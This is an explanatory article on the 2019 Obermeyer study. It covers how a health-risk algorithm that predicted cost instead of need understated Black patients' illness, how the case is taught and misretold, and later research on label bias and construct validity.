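# How the 2019 Obermeyer study of health costs as a proxy for health need became a standard example in machine-learning fairness

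## What did the 2019 study find, and how did it trace the cause?

In October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues reported in *Science* that a widely used American software program that ranked patients for extra care understated how ill Black patients were. Its developers had built it to predict each patient's costs, and hospitals treated the result as a forecast of each patient's needs. American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so an accurate forecast of costs could still understate Black patients' illness. The paper, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, is now a standard example in machine-learning fairness, which studies whether predictive models treat groups of people equitably.

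### The program and the score

A care management program gives patients with complex health needs extra nursing, extra primary care appointments and help with coordinating their treatment. Such programs are expensive, so a health system has to choose whom to enroll. Ideally it would pick the patients the program would help most, but that is hard to estimate because it means comparing each patient's future with and without the program. Health systems simplify the problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will gain the most, so they only have to predict who those patients are.

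A commercial model takes a patient's records from one year and produces a risk score for the next, which the hospital uses to rank patients. Developers train such a model on past cases to predict a recorded outcome, called the label. No health database has a column for "future health needs", so developers used future spending as the label, as Obermeyer (2024) explained to the US Senate Finance Committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*. Spending is a proxy for health needs, meaning a measurable quantity used in their place.

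Cost was a reasonable choice, because sick people's care does cost more and one purpose of the programs is to save money. Obermeyer also pointed out in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019) that cost data are in many datasets and need no cleaning. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools of this kind, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

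Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the manufacturer, but Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* (2019) identified the product as Impact Pro, which Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, sells to hospitals. Wyden (2024), in *Wyden Statement at Finance Committee Hearing on AI in Health Care*, also named Optum as the developer. By industry estimates, tools of this general type score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. That figure covers all such products, not only the one in the study.

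The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, along with the patients' later medical records, all from one large academic hospital. Researchers who audit commercial algorithms usually see only the outputs. The sample covered primary care patients from 2013 to 2015 whose insurance contracts made the hospital share the financial risk of their care. It contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as White. About 71% had commercial insurance and the rest had Medicare, the federal insurance that mainly serves people over 65. The hospital scored every patient each year and automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the program. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent the patient's primary care doctor background information and asked the doctor to consider enrollment.

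### Equal costs, unequal health

Whether the score was biased depends on what one checks it against. The test that Obermeyer and colleagues chose was calibration across groups: people with the same score should have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. Write R for the risk score, Y for the outcome and E for an average, and the condition is

E(Y | R, Black) = E(Y | R, White).

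There are other definitions of fairness, and they cannot all hold at once. Obermeyer and his colleagues chose this one because it matched how the hospital used the scores. They then ran the check with two different outcomes as Y.

Black and White patients with the same risk score had roughly equal costs the following year, so an auditor who compared only costs would have passed the algorithm. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, a gap of 3%. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059, a gap of 4%.

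At the same risk score, Black patients were in worse health than White patients. The main measure of health was the number of chronic conditions active that year. At the 97th percentile of risk, where automatic identification began, Black patients had 4.8 of these conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues translated these two gaps into mortality differences of 7.6% and 30%, respectively, using results from other trials and cohort studies rather than a count of deaths at the hospital.

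The economist David Autor presents the contrast as a puzzle for students in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (2025), a set of MIT lecture slides. He writes out the calibration equation and notes that it holds and that race plays no part in the score. He then asks what could be going wrong and gives the hint "What do you suppose Y is?"

### How an accurate forecast produced the gap

The algorithm's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims: age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. Its developers deliberately left out race, but this could not remove the bias, which came from using health costs as the label the algorithm was trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same number of chronic conditions and found that care for the Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year. When they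 compared patients with the same particular illnesses, the gap was $1,144.

Black patients had higher average costs than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were considerably sicker, with 1.90 active conditions each against 1.20. But they had 58% more active conditions and only 12% higher costs. The mix of spending also differed, with less spent on inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists for Black patients and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

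In an invented example, two women of the same age both have diabetes, high blood pressure, heart failure and kidney disease. One has a car and paid sick leave. She sees her specialists, has a planned procedure, and costs her insurer $36,000 in the year. The other works hourly shifts and lives two bus rides from the clinic. She misses most of her specialist appointments and costs $22,000. A model uses their claims histories to predict that each woman's costs will stay about the same the next year. If the hospital's cut-off is $30,000, the first woman goes into the program automatically and the second does not. Their actual costs the next year are $36,500 and $21,800, so the model would look excellent in an audit against spending. The second woman would have to become much sicker than the first to reach the cut-off. If obstacles like hers are more common among Black patients than among White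 patients, Black patients will be sicker on average than White patients with the same score.

In a much simplified example, a White patient costs k dollars a year for each chronic condition, and a Black patient with the same conditions costs g dollars less in total. A model that forecasts cost perfectly will give the score r to White patients with r/k conditions and to Black patients with (r + g)/k. At every score, then, Black patients have g/k more conditions. Better data or a more sophisticated model will not shrink this gap, because g is not a forecasting error. Researchers call this label bias, which is error that arises because the label relates to the quantity of interest differently in different groups.

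Obermeyer and his colleagues relied on earlier research for possible explanations of the spending gap. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain it. Poverty can still keep insured people from care if they lack transport or child care, or can't easily leave work for an appointment. Race may also have a direct effect, through discrimination or distrust of doctors. The strongest evidence they cited for a direct effect was a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. The 2019 data show the size of the spending gap but not how much each cause contributes to it.

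In a response carried by Government Technology, UnitedHealth Group said the study had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." That is true but only half of the finding, because hospitals used the score to find patients with complex needs, which required accuracy about health need rather than cost. New York's financial and health regulators took this view in a letter to the company that October, telling it to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it.

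### What a different label would change

The study contains three separate estimates of how much the choice of label mattered, and they come from different exercises on different data.

The study's most quoted result comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues took the commercial algorithm's ranking and looked for White patients above a cut-off who were healthier than Black patients below it. They swapped such pairs until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the percentage of automatically identified patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Black patients made up 11.9% of the whole sample, so they were already over-represented among those identified, but ranking by illness would have made them far more so. The increase measures the size of the health gap. It does not forecast the results of a replacement algorithm, because the swaps used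 the conditions that patients turned out to have, which a real model would have to predict, and only ever moved White patients out and Black patients in.

The label experiments came closer to testing what a real model could do. The researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the hospital's data, without using race, and tested them on the remaining third. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospitalizations), or the number of active chronic conditions. For each model, the researchers calculated what share of all costs and illnesses the patients at or above the 97th percentile accounted for, and what share of those patients were Black.

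| Label used in training | Share of total costs captured | Share of avoidable costs captured | Share of chronic conditions captured | Black share of top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The last column nearly doubles from top to bottom, while no other column varies by more than 4.4 percentage points. Obermeyer and colleagues named this effect label choice bias and described the models' predictive performance as notably similar. That description is a little generous, because the total-cost model captured about a third more of the spending than the chronic-conditions model did, a difference that matters for budgeting. But care management works mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, so avoidable cost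 is arguably the most important column. The chronic-conditions model captured half a percentage point less of that cost than the total-cost model. The baseline of 14.1% differs from the simulation's 17.7% because it comes from a new cost model fitted to this hospital's patients, not from the commercial product.

The remaining estimate came from the manufacturer, which the researchers contacted only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new label, an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. These results are the best evidence that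 the problem extended beyond one hospital, and they suggest that a developer can remove most of the gap without new statistical methods. However, the new label was tested on existing data. The researchers wrote that they hoped to include the improvement in a later version of the product, and Obermeyer told the Senate committee in 2024 that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use.

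### What doctors did with the scores

Optum's spokesman said in 2019 that such tools should never replace a doctor's knowledge of individual patients, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*. Doctors at the hospital in the study had a say, so researchers could check whether their judgment corrected the scores.

Doctors' decisions about whom to enroll in the care-management program hardly reduced the algorithm's bias. Of the patients who enrolled, who accounted for 1.3% of the sample's yearly records, 19.2% were Black. (The paper's descriptive table gives 18.2%.) Obermeyer and colleagues simulated enrolling patients at random within each narrow band of scores, at the hospital's actual rate for that band, and found that 18.3% would have been Black. They concluded that doctors redressed a small part of the bias, but their test of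 the difference gave a P value of 0.83, so it could easily be chance. If the hospital had instead picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band, the Black share would have been 26.9%. Ignoring the original scores and enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 29.2%.

Besides doctors' decisions, enrollment depended on which practice a patient attended, whether the patient lived in a nursing home and whether insurance coverage had been continuous. The simulations could not reproduce all such factors, so they are weak evidence about doctors' judgment in general. They do indicate that at this hospital, having a human in the process left the racial pattern in the scores more or less intact.

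### Whom the study covered, and what it assumed

The detailed results come from insured patients at one academic hospital. The manufacturer's check covered a wider area but again included only insured patients. The main comparison was between two racial groups, and the researchers sorted patients in a way that made it impossible to study people with more than one racial or ethnic identity. Black patients were outnumbered about seven to one. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who had no part in the study, told Scientific American that this was not a problem because it reflected the data that exist. In his testimony, Obermeyer extended the argument to poorer, rural and less-educated patients, and to anyone else who gets less care than they need. The same reasoning applies to these groups, but the 2019 paper did not measure those gaps.

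The researchers couldn't release the patient records because of hospital privacy rules, so they released a synthetic dataset with their code. They measured health by counting chronic conditions, but that count is itself a proxy, an objection that later researchers took up.

When health systems turned enrollment into a prediction problem, they assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the program. Obermeyer and his colleagues kept that assumption when they treated sicker patients as having a stronger claim to a place. They did not estimate how much the program would have helped any given patient. If the program helps most when patients are moderately ill, or when their illnesses respond well to closer attention, then a perfect forecast of illness would still enroll some of the wrong people.

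## How did the study become a standard example, and is it retold accurately?

Researchers soon cited the study in arguments that had little to do with hospitals. *No computation without representation* (Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara, 2020) cited it while arguing for a more diverse computing profession. Teachers of economics, data science and machine learning also adopted it, and practitioners still read it. Hongsup Shin, a data scientist who wrote it up for a journal club in Austin, wrote in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (2024) that the study's message about choosing the wrong target variable was still relevant.

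### In the classroom

New York University assigns the study in Responsible Data Science, a course with undergraduate and graduate versions. The 2022 course reader, Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, included it in a week on fairness and causality. In the 2025 reader, Stoyanovich's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness*, it comes right after two papers on risk scores and the conflicts between definitions of fairness. Mullainathan, a co-author of the study, also co-wrote one of those papers.

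Autor teaches the case at MIT in a course on microeconomics and public policy. After setting the puzzle about what the algorithm predicts, he gives a general definition of label bias. Write Y\* for the true health need, which nobody can observe, and Ỹ for the label that stands in for it. The label may be right on average, so that E(Ỹ) = E(Y\*), and still be wrong in opposite directions for the two groups:

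E(Ỹ − Y\* | Black) < 0 and E(Ỹ − Y\* | White) > 0.

A small group's error is easy to miss in an overall average. Black patients made up 11.9% of the 2019 sample. If a label understated their need by one condition each, overstating White patients' need by just 0.14 of a condition each would make the overall average correct. Autor adds that leaving race out of the data does not prevent this if the other inputs predict race.

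He then applies the idea outside medicine. Measures of high school performance mostly reflect how affluent the students are. Police records partly reflect how closely officers watch a neighborhood, and supervisors' ratings of employees reflect the supervisors' preferences. Some labels are also self-fulfilling. For example, low-income borrowers with poor credit scores pay higher interest, which worsens their credit.

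### An older idea

Obermeyer and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers had known for at least two decades that less is spent on Black patients than their needs would predict, and they cited work from 1997.

The idea that a design choice can turn social inequality into computer bias is about as old. The New York University reader includes *Bias in Computer Systems*, a 1996 paper in which Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum examined 17 systems in fields from banking to medicine. They sorted bias by whether it already exists in society, arises in technical design, or arises later in use. Under technical design they listed the "formalization of human constructs", which means forcing something qualitative into a form a computer can handle. The health-cost algorithm fits the first two categories, because the spending gap existed before anyone wrote the software and the developers formalized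 "health need" as dollars.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer had written about mismeasured labels in 2017. In 2019, Samir Passi and Solon Barocas published a study of problem formulation, data scientists' term for turning a vague goal into a variable that a model can predict. Kuhlman and colleagues describe the study as a mix of fieldwork and ideas from sociology and the history of science. Passi and Barocas found that teams keep revising what their model is supposed to predict and rarely weigh the ethics of the choice. Obermeyer and his colleagues cited this research and presented their own choice between cost and illness as an example of the same problem.

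### Why this case spread

The 2019 paper helps explain why the study became a standard example. Obermeyer and colleagues called their access to a working commercial algorithm a rare opportunity, because outside researchers can usually document a disparity but have to guess at its cause. They also argued that the same mechanism probably operates in other sectors, since many organizations use predicted risk to decide whom to help.

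The timing probably also helped, though this and the reasons that follow are inferences. Kuhlman and colleagues made a partial list of the datasets used in 2019 papers at two leading AI ethics conferences. Six of the papers tested for racial bias using records from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The only proprietary health scores on the list came from Obermeyer's research. Researchers who had argued for years over a few familiar datasets now also had a commercial product used in health care as an example.

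The case also shows unusually well that the result of a fairness test depends on what one measures, since calibration held for cost and failed for health. A simpler test, demographic parity, compares how often an algorithm selects people from each group. By this test the algorithm favored Black patients. They were 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so the algorithm selected them about 1.6 times as often as it selected White patients. Their average score was also slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile compared with the 50th for White patients.

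Sun, Bhave and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Phenotype Definitions for Algorithmic Fairness*, trace this test to a federal rule of thumb, under which agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The White rate here was about 63% of the Black rate, so an auditor who applied the rule mechanically would have concluded that the algorithm was harming White patients. The selection rates look unreasonable once one knows how much sicker the Black patients were.

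Two more features make the case useful to a teacher. The developers had already removed race from the inputs, so that obvious fix doesn't help. Developers could, however, try keeping the data and the training method and changing the label. Many other examples of algorithmic bias leave students with a disparity and no agreed way to reduce it. Autor's slides cover the puzzle, the cause and the repair in a single lecture.

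### Replicating the study on artificial patients

Students can also work through the analysis, because the researchers released their code and a synthetic dataset. *Replication Study* (2024), a machine-learning assignment by Phil Chodrow at Middlebury College, calls the paper "famous" and asks students to reproduce its main charts. The college set the assignment again in 2025. Students also watch Ruha Benjamin, a scholar of race and technology, briefly discuss the study. She wrote the commentary that *Science* published with it.

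After plotting illness and cost against the risk score, the students estimate the spending gap with a regression:

log(cost) ≈ a + w·B + (a polynomial in the number of chronic conditions),

where B is 1 for a Black patient and 0 for a White one. The quantity e^w estimates a Black patient's cost as a fraction of the cost of an equally sick White patient. If w came out at −0.2, for example, the fraction would be 0.82, or 82 cents on the dollar. Chodrow limits the regression to patients with five or fewer conditions, because costs swing wildly among the few patients who have more.

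He calls the method casual, and it might not reproduce the original paper's $1,801 gap. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of the patients with the highest costs. Students also have to drop everyone whose costs were zero, since zero has no logarithm. Some of those people may have needed care and received none, which is the most extreme form of the problem the study examines.

The assignment ends by asking which fairness criterion from *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, best describes the bias. Kuhlman and colleagues group the usual criteria into three families. Independence requires that scores not depend on group. Separation requires that scores not depend on group among people with the same outcome. Sufficiency requires that the outcome not depend on group among people with the same score. Calibration across groups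 is the version of sufficiency that compares only average outcomes, so sufficiency is the natural answer. A complete answer would also have to say whether the outcome is cost or health.

The researchers made the synthetic dataset with synthpop, a package for the R programming language. Synthpop usually works through a table one column at a time, modeling each column from the ones already done and drawing artificial values from that model. The resulting dataset contains no real patients but keeps many of the original patterns.

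A student who finds the racial gap in these synthetic data has reproduced the published pattern, which is a useful check on the code and on the student's understanding. The result provides no new evidence about real patients, because the synthetic data were generated from the same hospital records. If the hospital had systematically missed certain diagnoses, the synthetic data would probably miss them too. The manufacturer's analysis of its own national data was a much stronger test.

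Finer patterns in the synthetic data are also less trustworthy than the main ones. Chodrow's sample chart splits patients by sex, which tells students about the real hospital only if the synthesis preserved the joint relationship among race, sex, score and illness. He also could not reconcile the data with a chart in the paper that seems to sort patients into percentiles by their number of conditions. Nobody in the synthetic data has more than 17 conditions, and eighteen possible values cannot fill a hundred equal groups without arbitrary tie-breaking. Either the real data included patients with more conditions or the researchers broke ties. Chodrow told his students to plot the number of conditions instead.

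### Where retellings go wrong

Most writers get the main point about the cost proxy right. Their mistakes are usually about the 46.5% figure or how the algorithm used cost.

Some of the confusion about the figure began with the researchers. In the abstract of *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, they wrote that remedying the disparity would raise "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help" from 17.7% to 46.5%. These percentages are the Black share of the patients whom the hospital would automatically identify, though the wording suggests the share of all Black patients who would get help. That second reading is impossible because the sample contained about 100,000 yearly records, 11,929 of them for Black patients. The top 3% comes to roughly 3,000 records, while 46.5% of the Black patients' records would be about 5,500. By the same arithmetic, the simulation raised a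 Black patient's chance of being identified in a given year from about 4.5% to about 12%.

The abstract also leaves out that the figure came from a simulation. In a talk summary for Microsoft, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions for Millions*, Obermeyer wrote that removing bias would "double the number" of high-risk Black patients identified, although the second of the same two percentages, which he then gave, is 2.6 times the first.

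Huang, Kim and Schermer (2022), in *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, went further and attributed the increase to replacing the proxy. (Their sentence accidentally describes the bad proxy as the replacement.) But the 46.5% came from the swap simulation, and changing the label in a real model raised the Black share only from 14.1% to 26.7%. Their lesson that developers should check their proxies carefully still holds, but a hospital that relied on their account would expect more than twice the percentage-point gain that the retrained model delivered.

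The Social Science Research Council's listing for the study is more careful, saying that Obermeyer and colleagues "estimated" that bias cuts the number of Black patients identified by more than half. This fairly describes the simulation, but the retrained models imply a cut of just under half.

Huang and colleagues also wrote that the algorithm discriminated by giving Black patients lower risks, but Black patients' average score was slightly higher than White patients'. It was low only relative to how ill they were. As Autor points out, a Black patient and a White patient with the same medical history got the same score.

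Other errors affect only the scale. One of Autor's slides refers to 100,009 patients, but that is the number of yearly records; the study had 49,618 patients. The figure of 200 million people is easy to misapply because it covers a whole class of commercial tools. In a January 2019 conference abstract, the authors put this one algorithm's reach at 70 million. Using the larger number for the single product would overstate its reach almost threefold but wouldn't change the explanation of the bias.

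Mistakes about the cause matter more. Kuhlman and colleagues attributed the health gap to how the score treats illnesses that are more common in one group, although they then correctly identified cost as the proxy. The first explanation has some support, since matching patients on their particular illnesses, not just the number, shrinks the spending gap by roughly a third. But a developer who only adjusted how the score weighs each disease would leave most of the problem in place.

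A 2026 paper, *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, describes the proxy accurately but presents the case as a lesson about biased training data. That is defensible, since the label is part of the training data. But "biased data" usually suggests missing patients or faulty records, and the standard advice is to collect more data, though more cost records would not have closed the gap.

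Sun and colleagues changed the lesson most, by writing that the algorithm was biased because it was "primarily focused on cost minimization". The algorithm predicted costs but did nothing to minimize them, and the hospital used its scores to offer extra nursing and appointments to the patients with the highest predicted bills. The confusion is understandable, because hospitals run these programs partly to save money. But the scores would understate Black patients' needs even at a hospital that was not trying to save money. The accurate account would also have suited Sun and colleagues' paper better, because it is about how researchers' definitions of a disease can leave out patients who have less access to care, a problem similar to the one Obermeyer and his colleagues found.

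## What did research on measurement and label bias build on the case?

Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who both worked on the 2019 study, drew a general lesson from it in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021). They argued that algorithms trained to predict mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and scale it up. They called this a distinct mechanism of bias that is harder to detect than the others researchers had described.

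Label bias is harder to detect than unrepresentative data because the usual checks rely on the label. If a training set contains too few Black patients, the model will probably make larger errors for them, which an auditor can find by comparing predictions with recorded outcomes. If the recorded outcome is itself wrong, the same comparison can show no bias, as it did for health costs. Researchers needed a way to examine the label itself, and social scientists had already developed one.

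### Cost as a measurement of need

Psychologists and political scientists often study quantities they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or ideology. They call these quantities constructs and infer them from things they can observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021), first posted in December 2019, urged computer scientists to work the same way. It argued that many of the harms people attribute to algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and the data that stand in for it.

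Measurement errors do little harm if they cancel out, as the errors in repeated ruler readings do. But Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where men exaggerate their height more often than women do, and by larger amounts. Averaging those self-reports would not give a fair comparison of men's and women's heights.

Hospitals make two inferences when they choose patients for care management. They use patients' needs to judge who is likely to benefit, and patients' costs to judge those needs. Jacobs and Wallach focus on the second inference.

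Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects and apply four of them to health costs. Cost lacks content validity because it reflects access to care as well as health. It has poor predictive validity because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using a measurement, and Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the models worsen racial disparities in health. That is plausible, but the 2019 study did not track how missing a place in the program affected patients.

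Their argument about discriminant validity, the requirement that a measurement not accidentally capture other constructs, is weaker. They note that only 18% of the patients identified for enrollment were Black and say this contradicts expectations, given how much worse Black Americans' health is. But 18% was well above Black patients' share of the sample, as one would expect for a sicker group. It was still too low given how sick Black patients were, but nobody could tell that from the 18% figure alone.

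Convergent validity is agreement with other measurements of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach do not apply it to this case, but in discussing arrest records they warn that agreement means little if the other measurements share the same flaw. The warning also applies to the Society of Actuaries' comparison of risk tools, because the Society judged them all by how well they predicted cost.

### The count of conditions is a proxy too

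Obermeyer and colleagues' main measure of health, a count of chronic conditions, is open to the same objection as cost because it also depends on access to care. A condition is counted only after a doctor has diagnosed and recorded it, so a patient who rarely sees a doctor can have diabetes for years before it appears in the records.

Under-recording of Black patients' conditions would be more of a problem for the study's remedy than for its finding. If doctors had recorded 95% of White patients' conditions and 90% of Black patients', the 3.8 conditions reported for White patients at the 97th percentile would stand for about 4.0, and the 4.8 reported for Black patients for about 5.3. The true gap would then be wider than the published one. But a new model that predicted recorded conditions would still rank Black patients too low.

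Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, proposed using several imperfect labels together instead of looking for one good one. They treated health as a hidden variable that influences eight measurements: the number of chronic conditions, total cost, avoidable cost, blood pressure, and laboratory results for diabetes, anemia, kidney function and cholesterol. In simplified form, measurement j for a patient with hidden health H is

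Y_j = a_j + b_j·H + d_j·W + error,

where W is 1 for a White patient and 0 for a Black one. If d_j is zero, the measurement means the same thing in both groups. Otherwise, equally healthy patients get different readings depending on their race.

Boeschoten and colleagues tried this on the synthetic data that Obermeyer's team had released. They approximated the commercial risk score, with a rank correlation of 0.82, then estimated the effect of race on the score and removed it by treating every patient as Black when making predictions. Black patients were still sicker at the same score, and the gap had shrunk only slightly. When they predicted the hidden variable instead of cost, most of the gap disappeared. That result is partly by construction, because the number of chronic conditions is one of the eight measurements used for the new score.

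They also estimated that White patients' care cost 21.9% more than that of equally healthy Black patients (95% confidence interval 18.7% to 25.2%). The number of recorded chronic conditions also differed by race at equal health, but the paper's text and a table caption give opposite directions for the difference. The text is probably right, since it is consistent with the 2019 finding on cost. If so, White patients also had more recorded conditions than equally healthy Black patients, as one would expect if doctors diagnose Black patients less completely.

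The model assumes linear relationships and normally distributed errors. It also assumes that, among equally healthy patients, the measurements are unrelated to one another. That is doubtful here because easy access to a doctor raises both a patient's costs and the number of diagnoses on file. If most of the eight measurements miss the same untreated patients, combining them will not correct the error. The laboratory results help because they measure the body directly, but they exist only when someone has ordered the tests.

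### What causal diagrams add

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) defines a biased proxy using causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. If health influences the proxy, the proxy is unbiased when race does not help predict its value for patients whose health is already known. Cost fails this condition because equally ill Black and White patients have different costs.

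They then used the synthetic data to show that a well-meant correction can make a disparity worse. They trained a model to predict cost without using race. At the same score, White patients had higher costs and Black patients had more chronic conditions. An auditor who trusted cost would conclude that Black patients' scores were too high, and might add race to the model to correct them. When Mhasawade and colleagues added race, costs became equal at the 55th percentile, where doctors begin to consider patients for the program, but the gap in chronic conditions widened. The race-blind model had given Black patients somewhat higher scores than their spending justified, and adding race removed that advantage.

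This experiment assumes that the number of chronic conditions is an unbiased proxy, but Boeschoten and colleagues' results cast doubt on that assumption. Mhasawade and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs at least one unbiased proxy, and they do not settle how to recognize a biased proxy without an unbiased one.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists measurement error alongside four problems that arise when a decision affects the outcome a model predicts. For example, if a care management program works, a patient who enrolls will end the year healthier than she otherwise would have, and a model trained on her record will underestimate the needs of similar patients. Nobody can observe how she would have done without the program, and her doctor may have enrolled her for reasons that were never recorded. This probably mattered little in the 2019 data, because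 enrolled patients accounted for only 1.3% of the yearly records.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend checking the label separately from the model, because testing a model on new patients only shows how well it predicts the label. One check is to train a model on one proxy and test it on several others, as Obermeyer's team had done. Another is the Oracle Test, a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues in which one imagines that a model predicts the proxy perfectly and considers what would still be wrong. If the algorithm predicted cost perfectly, Black patients would still be sicker than White patients with the same score.

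### Why more data can make a prediction worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that the common practice of giving a model every available variable can fail when the label is biased. Developers do this because they expect useful information to help and useless information to do no harm.

Let Y be a patient's true need and let cost be the label. A simple model uses only X, the patient's current health, and its prediction S is the average cost of patients with the same X. A larger model also uses Z, such as past spending, and makes the prediction C. The difference D = C − S is the adjustment that Z produces. Among patients with the same X, the adjustments average zero, because Z moves some patients up and others down. One can then write the change in mean squared error on true need as

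E(C − Y)² − E(S − Y)² = E(D²) − 2·E[Cov(D, Y | X)].

E(D²), the larger model's improvement in predicting cost, is never negative. The covariance measures how well the adjustment tracks true need among patients with the same current health. The larger model predicts need better only if twice the average covariance exceeds E(D²). If Z shifts the predictions in the wrong direction, making the covariance negative, the larger model always predicts need worse.

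Suppose two equally common kinds of patients have the same recorded health. Those with easy access to care need $10,000 of care next year and will spend $12,000. Those with poor access have some undiagnosed illnesses, so they need $12,000 of care but will spend only $8,000. The simple model predicts $10,000 for everyone because their recorded health is the same. The larger model also uses past spending, which differs with access, so it correctly predicts $12,000 for patients with easy access and $8,000 for the others. With amounts in thousands of dollars, the mean squared error for cost falls from 4 to 0, while the error for need rises from 2 to 10. The larger model also ranks the patients who need less care above those who need more.

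Adding a variable can make predictions of need less accurate even when it correctly indicates which patients need more care. If the patients with easy access needed $11,000 of care and the others $10,000, the error in predicting need would still rise from 0.5 to 2.5, because the groups differ more in spending than in need. The standard advice works when the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise.

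Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then trained two models to predict cost on the synthetic data. One used 150 predictors, including past spending, age, sex and race, and the simpler one used only the 128 that described current health. The researchers counted patients as high-need if they had at least three chronic conditions the following year. The simpler model enrolled more high-need patients and more Black patients at every program size they assumed. A developer who has only cost data can therefore still reduce the harm from a bad label by limiting the predictors to current health.

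It is harder to know in advance which variables to drop. The researchers removed spending and demographic variables together, so their test does not show which of the 22 caused the harm. A developer without data on true need must also assume how each variable relates to it.

### Tests for a bad label

Two recent methods aim to catch a bad label before anyone uses the model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a tool that estimates how hard each group's data are to learn. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs records, and tracks how the reconstruction errors change as the sample grows. If this difficulty differs greatly between the Black and White patients whom a label marks as high-risk, the label may be picking out different kinds of patients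 in the two groups.

The researchers took a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients from the public health-cost data and compared the three labels from the 2019 experiments. When they used total cost to define high risk, the two groups differed by 0.47 on AEquity's scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.52. The scale is a base-2 logarithm of sample size, so one group would need about 1.4 times as many patients as the other. Avoidable cost also produced a significant difference, but with active chronic conditions the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Among low-risk patients, all three labels produced significant differences, and the difference was smallest with chronic conditions.

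AEquity thus identified the least biased of the three labels from a small sample, but in a case where researchers already knew the answer. It can only compare the labels its users supply. A label that misses many illnesses in one group could still make both groups look equally easy to learn.

In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) offers a statistical test for discriminant validity. The user names an outcome that the algorithm should not be predicting, such as race, and one or more acceptable outcomes. The test rescales the algorithm's scores to fit each outcome separately, then checks whether the scores predict the acceptable outcomes reliably better than the forbidden one. Passing is evidence that they do, but failing is inconclusive because the sample may be too small.

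Coston applied this test to a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their test scores and college grades. The model passed for gender but failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students. However, 93% of the students in the data were White, so a model could predict most students' race well with almost no information about them, and rescaling does not remove this advantage. On a measure that does not depend on group sizes, the model scored 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, where 0.5 is chance, which supports Coston's concern about it. But a second model, which Coston had trained to conceal race, also failed, even though its scores correlated less with race than with any of the three measures of academic success. That failure may be due more to the makeup of the data than to the model.

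Coston did not run the test on the health-cost data. Race would be a poor choice of forbidden outcome there, because Black and White patients had nearly the same average score. It would make more sense to use cost and check whether the scores predict illness better than they predict spending.

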